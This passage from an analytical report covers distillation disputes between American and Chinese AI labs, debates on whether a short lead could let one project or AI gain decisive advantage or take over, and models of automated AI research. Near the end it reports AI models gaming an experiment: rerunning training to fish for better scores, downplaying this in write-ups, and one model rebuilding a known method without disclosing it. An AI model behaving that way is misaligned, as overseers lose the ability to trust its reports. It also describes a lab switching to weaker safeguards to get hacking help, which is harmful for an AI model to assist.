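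Broader comparisons show smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its makers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation alone saved less than that. OpenAI's small models, which it distils from its large ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. That figure understates the gap, because easy questions hide differences and the "mini" models are often worse at recalling facts. Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving is a judgement based on these few cases.

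### Learning to reason without a teacher

DeepSeek also trained a model called R1-Zero with no examples of reasoning from a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how. DeepSeek took the pretrained version of V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt i received a reward rᵢ for a correct answer in the right format. The training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

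Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training made attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Over about 10,000 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, less than two percentage points below the finished R1's score.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning the pretrained model on a few thousand conversational examples and then using reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, still well below R1-Zero's, and the first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%. The examples gave R1 a useful start, but R1-Zero's result shows that they were not essential for strong reasoning in mathematics.

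R1-Zero was trained from V3, which may still have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by those models, but says it did not include them deliberately. If this account is right, a follower can develop strong reasoning without querying a leader's model, although nobody has shown that it could do so if its training data contained no text from a leader's model.

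### The accusations

According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its protections to collect o1's hidden reasoning for R1. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers.

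Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched named researchers or the public profiles of senior staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* raised Alibaba's total to 151 million exchanges and accused seven companies in all.

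| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

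Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. If so, anyone testing those companies' models through their online services might sometimes have been testing Claude. This would not affect tests that examiners ran on their own downloaded copies of a model, as the American government did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

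The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In a statement on 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said the claims lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It added that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on Anthropic's accusation for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published.

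The ministry is right that distillation goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's parameters, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to use their models' answers this way.

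### Did it make the followers' models much better?

Anthropic's evidence that Chinese companies collected Claude's answers is detailed, though outsiders have not seen most of it. There are also some independent signs that Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs. Ho mentions analyses of word choice which suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but he is unsure how much weight to give them. Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude, which Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text.

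There is far less evidence about how much their models improved. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but offered no measurement. In September it said its own research had found a significant gain from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but did not say how large the gain was.

In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, calling distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can run a large, sophisticated campaign and gain little from it. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025. The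 agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the mistake makes their account of R1 less reliable.

Token counts roughly indicate what the campaigns could have achieved. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. That is far more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and enough to make a real difference. Interconnects thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. But on the same assumption, they come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. The effect may therefore be more than negligible, although many of the exchanges had Claude grade answers rather than write them.

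The later totals are much larger. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the amount DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Even if most of those tokens were useless, Alibaba would have had more teaching material than any of the published experiments used.

Lambert still thinks distillation is becoming less important. He says a teacher's examples are most useful for getting started in a new field, such as research-level physics. Most of the work comes later, and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes a similar argument from experience at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils. In reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are little use. Losing access to American models would therefore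 not slow Chinese developers much, and they could hire local experts to write examples, as American companies already do.

Beren adds that the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks and checking answers reliably. But Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge answers. So reinforcement learning may not make followers as independent of the leader as Beren suggests. Lambert doubts that Claude's help with grading improved the results much, and says that using the strongest models this way would be too expensive.

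Kimi K3 is a useful test of these views. The three agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. Axios reported in June that Anthropic shut off access for everyone for part of that time, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model. Lambert's timing argument is good but not decisive. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, so a prepared company can start collecting data quickly, and a developer can add a round of fine-tuning late in training. Moonshot may have used some of Fable 5's answers, but they are unlikely to account for much of Kimi K3's ability.

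### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student model that only copies its teacher's average answer will usually end up a little worse than the teacher. When answers can be checked, the follower can raise this limit by keeping only the correct ones, which can make its training examples better than the teacher's usual work. If the teacher solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a teacher that is right half the time will produce at least one correct answer in four attempts about 94% of the time. The follower can also combine the strengths of several teachers.

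According to Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic could use Opus without restriction and knew how it had trained both models. A competitor that sees only some of Opus's answers has neither advantage.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that copying also works less well on long tasks. A student model that imitates each step correctly 99% of the time will get through 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only 37% of the time. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that none of the teacher's examples covered, which makes further mistakes more likely. A model trained by reinforcement learning makes its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them. The leaders increasingly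 compete on tasks with hundreds of steps, so this weakness matters more than it did in 2023.

A follower that wants first place therefore needs good reinforcement learning of its own or a new method. Chinese developers have shown that they can do reinforcement learning well, so their use of distillation does not mean they must stay behind. But they have not yet passed the leaders on the broad indexes.

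### Could the leaders stop it?

Anthropic tries to prevent distillation by blocking requests that look like it, banning the accounts behind them and asking customers it suspects to prove who they are. Customers now see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training other models, and newer versions make the full reasoning harder to extract. The American agencies suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. Google also began hiding its Gemini models' reasoning, probably to prevent distillation, according to Interconnects.

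These defences have worked only partly. Anthropic says that when Z.ai tried to use Fable 5 to improve its models' hacking skills, Fable's safeguards foiled the attempt. Z.ai then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because their safeguards were weaker. Each leader's protection therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards. Lambert adds that the best teacher model is often a smaller one rather than the strongest, so shutting followers out of the newest models may not slow them much.

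Penalties could help if companies could reliably identify distillers. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models the market and finds that, with reliable detection, a large enough penalty always deters distillation. The penalty has to be larger when detection is unreliable, so deterring a distiller that expects to gain $10 million and has a 1% chance of being caught would take a penalty of over $1 billion. Penalizing a company in another country is also a political decision. In September 2026, China threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against its AI companies over distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

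The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected customers. But selling access helps pay for the next model, and a company that withdrew its models would lose customers to competitors that kept selling theirs. Interconnects predicts that no leading company will take that risk. A leader can instead sell its second-best model and keep the best for itself, so that followers always learn from an older one. How much revenue it gives up depends on whether its competitors do the same.

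Ho's guess gives a rough idea of how much further behind followers would fall if the leaders cut them off completely. Suppose distillation makes a follower's computing three to five times as effective, and the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year. Losing distillation would put the follower another ln 3 / ln 24 to ln 5 / ln 24 years behind, or four to six months. That would be a large setback for Chinese developers, who have recently been about four to eight months behind. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because they could hire experts or distil from open-weight models instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, since large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

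Cutting off access would do much less to widen the gaps between the leading American companies. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general customers, yet within five months OpenAI reached the maximum score on one of the hacking tests where Mythos Preview had stood out. OpenAI had the chips and researchers to improve its own models, so it did not need answers from Anthropic's models to catch up.

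## What does a lead of a few months mean when progress speeds up?

Rivals stayed within a few months of each other while people still did most of the research. If AI systems made research 10 or 100 times faster, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today, or the lead could shrink to a few days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that the same lead would matter far more, but in 2021 he withdrew a key step in the argument.

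### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that one project, or one AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He gave this estimate while accepting a forecast he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster." Many people thought this forecast ruled out a single leader, because growth would be continuous and spread over many projects that traded with and copied one another.

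He based this on military history. He imagined giving countries Elo ratings for their ability to make war, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, enough to win nine times out of ten. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships did the same to them. If one great power had got 30 years ahead of the others, he concluded, it could have taken over the world. None did, because several powers were always near the front and kept each other in check.

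If progress runs ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 years used to. At 100 times the speed, the same change takes between three and four months, about as long as the quickest rival took to match OpenAI's models in 2025.

Some readers doubted the history. One replied that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied its tanks. The reader added that American forces in Afghanistan had roughly a 30-year lead in equipment and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed. He accepted the point about Afghanistan but was unsure what it implied for AI. The 30-year figure is therefore a rough guess about what it takes to win wars, and all the later figures are uncertain too because they depend on it.

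### Projects that hoard their ideas

A project also has to get that far ahead and stay there. Christiano had argued that a small group would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that it would not have to. In the model, each project discovers ideas at some rate and chooses to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all the published ideas, plus its own hoard.

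Suppose the leader discovers 12 ideas a year, nine rivals discover 10 each, and everyone publishes half. After a year there are 51 public ideas. The leader can use 57 ideas and each rival can use 56. The leader has made only about an eighth of the discoveries, yet it knows more than anyone else, and its margin grows by one idea every year. If knowing more ideas helps a project discover new ones, the margin grows faster.

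Projects can lose their hoards through leaks and spies, or by selling products that others take apart. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly during the takeoff, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. He also expected investors to remain patient, as DeepMind's parent company had been while DeepMind lost about a billion dollars a year. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project.

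In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The first company is a year ahead of the second, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed of that period, it would be like 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

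### The retraction

While working on an improved version of the essay, Kokotajlo found a mistake that none of his critics had noticed, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He had confused a lead in ideas, which is how many more ideas the leader has than its rival, with a lead in clock time, which is how long the rival will take to reach the number the leader has now. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to be the same number of months ahead.

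He compared two projects to identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. Similarly, if all projects hoard all their ideas, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays the same.

Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public sources. In the car comparison, 90% of the front car's acceleration then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but they are soon going so fast that the second car covers that distance in a fraction of a second. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the 20th century.

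He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of that length were reasonably common. But he withdrew the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for several years. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

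### A six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up

The two extremes are easy to work out. Suppose one developer is six months ahead and progress then becomes ten times as fast.

If both developers follow the same path six months apart, the follower stays six months behind. Once the faster pace has lasted six months, that gap equals five years of progress at today's rate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (Davidson, 2025) gives an economic example. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If growth in both countries accelerates along the same path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but its economy is now 128 times as large because those 14 years contain seven doublings.

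If instead the gap in ideas stays fixed, the follower is behind by only six months of progress at today's rate. At ten times that rate, the follower makes that much progress in 18 days.

Real cases fall somewhere in between. Let L be the number of ideas the leader can use and F the number the follower can use. Suppose both receive public ideas at rate u, and each also makes private discoveries in proportion to what it already knows:

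dL/dt = u + wL and dF/dt = u + wF.

The gap L − F therefore grows at the rate w. If a constant share h of the leader's new ideas stays secret, then by the time progress is s times as fast, the lead in ideas is s^h times its starting size, and the lead in clock time is about s^(h−1) times its starting length. These are the results for a lead that starts at six months.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that are its own secrets | Lead in today's progress, 10 times the speed | Lead in clock time, 10 times the speed | Lead in today's progress, 100 times the speed | Lead in clock time, 100 times the speed |
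|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 18 days | 6 months | 2 days |
| 10% | 8 months | 23 days | 10 months | 3 days |
| 30% | 1 year | 36 days | 2 years | 7 days |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 58 days | 5 years | 18 days |
| All | 5 years | 6 months | 50 years | 6 months |

Only the bottom right of the table meets Kokotajlo's 30-year standard. If half of the leader's new ideas were public, progress would have to speed up 3,600 times for a six-month lead to meet that standard. His claim about a company with 30% of the research is also hard to derive from this model. Even a lead that started at three years would amount to only 12 years at 100 times the speed. The claim is more plausible if the company's share rises during the takeoff, which could happen if its private research speeds up more than everyone else's.

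The rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, the one measured speed-up in the record. OpenAI's rivals trailed GPT-4 by almost 12 months, but the lag fell to three or four months in 2025. At the faster pace, the gap in points would have doubled if rivals had stayed almost 12 months behind, and even an unchanged gap would have meant a lag of about six months. The lag fell further than that, so the gap in points narrowed too.

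Both kinds of lead shrank, so followers did better than they would in either extreme case, probably because several companies had acquired the money and chips to compete. This is evidence that leads in capability don't automatically widen when progress speeds up. But it is only one case, in which progress became twice as fast, the starting point was a single unusually long lead, and people still did most of the research.

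The model also assumes that only ideas matter. Each company has to buy its own chips, so computing power does not spread the way a published idea does. In Kokotajlo's comparison, computing power is part of the engine rather than the wind, so it tends to preserve a lead in clock time. A leader that publishes most of its methods could still stay months ahead if its rivals acquire the same computing power months later.

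### Would copying speed up too?

How much of the leader's work stays private depends partly on how fast others can copy it. Kokotajlo returned to this in 2025 in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* with Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought. He argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If one country were innovating at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still take about as long as before to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then.

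Davidson replied that the engineers elsewhere would have AI as well. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Kokotajlo then realised that they were imagining different situations. He had been thinking of one country with superintelligent AI and others with none, while Davidson assumed that the followers' AI was about six months behind.

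Kokotajlo thought the followers would still be too slow. He estimated by eye that, in the takeoff *AI 2027* describes, an AI project six months behind would speed up research by only about a hundredth as much as the leader's. Davidson agreed that six months would be an enormous gap in a takeoff this fast, equivalent to about a millionfold difference in effective compute. He compared it to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. He granted that copying with the weaker AI might well be too slow, but he expected the software explosion to fizzle out eventually. He thought the followers would then reach about the same level and might still have years to catch up economically.

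Kokotajlo also expected leaks to become rarer once AI systems did all the sensitive work, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get close to them. Methods could then no longer spread through people changing jobs, which was the main way they spread between 2023 and 2025. This would also counter much of his own retraction, since leaks would become rarer just as progress sped up.

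Rivals could still learn from the leader in other ways for as long as it sold its technology. Davidson thought sales and publicity had probably done more than spies to spread OpenAI's method for reasoning models, and customers could distil any model they could query.

### When could months be decisive?

Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, makes the best-known claim that a short lead could decide the outcome. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He adds that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

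The claim about years fits his other numbers. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is slightly more than a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, two or three years would bring at least 20 or 30 years of progress, and six months would bring about five. For six months to equal the coalition's lead over Iraq, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times as fast as normal.

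For the shorter lead, Aschenbrenner argues instead that a few months could separate AI systems roughly as capable as people from far more capable ones. The more capable systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. On this view, crossing that capability threshold matters more than how many years of progress the leader is ahead. The argument still requires a takeoff so short that the follower has not crossed the threshold by the time the leader can act.

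His calculation also depends on the follower being unable to steal the leader's work. Aschenbrenner wrote that security at American companies was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, and might steal a finished automated AI researcher and use it to start its own intelligence explosion. He argued that the United States would have the decisive lead only if it locked down its laboratories.

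He wanted the lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, but one two months ahead would have no time for this. Rivals keep working during a pause, so a leader three weeks ahead can pause for only three weeks before they catch up, even if its lead in ideas has grown.

### Trade, size and coalitions

Christiano had other objections to the 2019 argument, which don't depend on the mistake Kokotajlo later found. The first was that a company benefits from letting others pay to use its technology, because it can spend the money on more research. A company that hoards everything earns less than its competitors and falls behind them in computing power. Christiano added that if a company's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, the company could take over the world by selling products.

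Kokotajlo answered that this was true only in the long run, since investors or a rich parent company could support a project for several years. He doubted that anyone could take over by selling products, because governments would tax, nationalise or copy a company that became too successful. But the discussion persuaded him that patient investors might not be enough. In an economy that was growing explosively, the people rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be far poorer than those who could fund it the next, so the hoarder's lead would shrink along with its share of the money. He suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the boom and spending the proceeds on a secret project.

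Another participant suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. Frontier developers have mostly done this since 2022, so Christiano's choice between trading and hoarding was less strict than it seemed. This protection is imperfect, however, because competitors can use distillation to train their own models on an AI's outputs.

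Christiano's second objection was about size. A project with more computing power than the rest of the world combined would already account for a large part of world spending, so he thought it would be a coalition of states rather than a project. If the project were small but still larger than any single rival, he argued, that advantage would be enough only if economies of scale mattered so much that leaving the project small would be a gigantic market failure. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant only more computing power than any single rival, and that he was not sure whether this implied a market failure.

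The 30-year comparison has a similar weakness, because it concerns great powers. A closer analogy would be to send one company, rather than the whole of Germany, 30 years into the past. A project that spends $1 billion a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to equal it. A developer that spent $100 billion a year would still have to double ten times. Kokotajlo thought income was a poor measure of who could take over, and gave the example of Hernán Cortés, who had a tiny fraction of Mexico's wealth and population but ruled it within three years of landing.

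They agreed much more about countries than about companies. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* records that Christiano, to the author's surprise, accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily," and that this would happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. Rivalry among American companies does not protect against that outcome.

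The third objection was that if a leading country or company hoarded its discoveries, the others could form a coalition and share theirs only with each other. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depended on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might win. But Christiano thought computing power, energy and data mattered more than rare individuals, and he expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, with no small group in charge.

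Kokotajlo's better reply was that a coalition has to keep its ideas secret from the leader, or the leader will use them along with its own. Secrecy is harder for thousands of organisations than for one company, so an effective coalition would have to put a few people in control or cut the leader off completely. The recent record partly supports him, since the leading American companies read the papers that Chinese open-weight developers publish but reveal much less about their own methods. But he thought the likely result would be two or three blocs of almost equal strength, which would itself be a multipolar outcome.

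Davidson argues that coalitions could matter even if the leader is a country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got the technology for explosive growth at the same time, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States if it stood alone, because their combined economy would start three times as large. That argument weakens if the United States gets the technology first and its economy grows to more than half of the world total before the others have it.

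### The lead and the length of the takeoff

Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, and Kokotajlo multiplied the head start by the speed of progress, which amounts to the same comparison. If a takeoff brings P years of progress at today's rate in T years, the average speed-up is P/T. A lead that stays at τ calendar years is then worth τ × P/T years of progress at today's rate. This is the head start times the speed-up, as in Kokotajlo's method, and it equals P times Bostrom's ratio, τ/T.

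Suppose the takeoff brings 50 years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the leader is four months ahead throughout. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the lead is worth less than two years of that progress. If it lasts one year, the lead is worth about 17 years. If it lasts four months, the leader finishes as the follower begins, and the lead is worth all 50. The gaps measured in 2025 are compatible with all three cases, because they measure the lead in calendar time and not how long a takeoff would last.

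These figures are upper limits for any real developer because they assume that the leader shares nothing. At the average speed of the one-year takeoff, 50 times today's, a leader that got half of its new ideas from public sources would be only about 17 days ahead of its rival. That lead would equal a little over two years of progress at today's speed, instead of 17 years.

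## Would automated AI research end the pattern?

The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast progress becomes once AI systems do the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that progress could become very fast. The 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence so far, but they call that evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

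Automated AI research could make progress explosive without widening the gaps between developers, because it might speed them all up equally.

### The feedback loop

AI systems that can do research add to a company's research workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which in turn make it larger and more capable. Chan and colleagues focus on software because companies can use a better model for research almost at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

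The automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about tenfold either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now have thousands of people doing research. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's models.

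A bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger. Let A be the quality of a company's software and E its research effort. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. After full automation, the AI systems are the workforce, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time when r = λ/β is above 1, falls when r is below 1 and stays constant when r equals 1.

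Ho, of Epoch AI, and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality raises the pace by 31% and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI systems can do all the research, which they can't yet.

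These figures are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for r are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and it may have produced some of the gains credited to researchers' effort. The λ value of 1.40 is a reason to suspect this, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. Taken literally, the equation also gives infinite progress in less than 19 months.

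Some of the errors could go the other way. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been very important since 2024. The calculation also treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but one brilliant researcher might find things that no number of mediocre ones would.

### What could slow the loop down

Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider. Another is the supply of computing power and data. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips that thousands of people use today.

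The evidence is mixed on whether computing power would limit automated AI research. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they might get better at it with more research. Kaplan's view that computing power is perhaps the most important resource in AI research suggests that it is a real bottleneck, at least for now.

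Data is a smaller problem for AI research than for many other fields. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, but models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts, once those attempts are checked. An AI system can likewise change some training code, run it and see whether the result improves, whereas a biologist often has to wait for a slow and noisy experiment.

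Some tasks may also stay hard to automate and delay the rest of the research. Tom Davidson and three co-authors found that, in theory, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. The last friction is training time, which can be three months or more for a frontier model and which extra researchers do not shorten. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training.

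Training time limits how far a company can pull ahead, as well as how fast AI improves. If each new model takes at least three months to train, a company with a four-month lead can train only one more generation before its rival reaches its current level.

### How much research AI already does

The most detailed published figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. It reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

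Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If half of an engineer's time once went on work other than coding, and that work could not go any faster, even instant coding could only double the engineer's useful output. The other three-quarters of the code would have to depend on the rest of the job also speeding up, or be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic gives examples of such extra code, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. A post by Kwa, a METR researcher, and the discussion below it work through similar cases.

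A broader measure followed in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, grouped them, and rated each group on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but none was fully autonomous. One Claude model studied how each task was done and another gave the ratings, so the 26% is partly Claude's assessment of itself.

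About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time, according to 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*.

People still have an advantage in deciding what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

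### Epoch AI's test of invention

A better test of full automation is whether an AI system can discover something useful by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen the researchers' paper or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and had to improve on a strong existing method.

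GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing. A company that automated research with these models would have to check every result, so human review would limit its speed.

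Newer models did better, partly because they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but abandoned the attempt. Even models that were familiar with the paper or had been given it did not match the original result.

Knowing the answer helped, which suggests that AI systems can copy an idea more easily than they can invent one, as Davidson had argued. That would help followers. But a model that has only read about a method may not get its full benefit, so a leaked idea would not immediately put a follower level with the leader.

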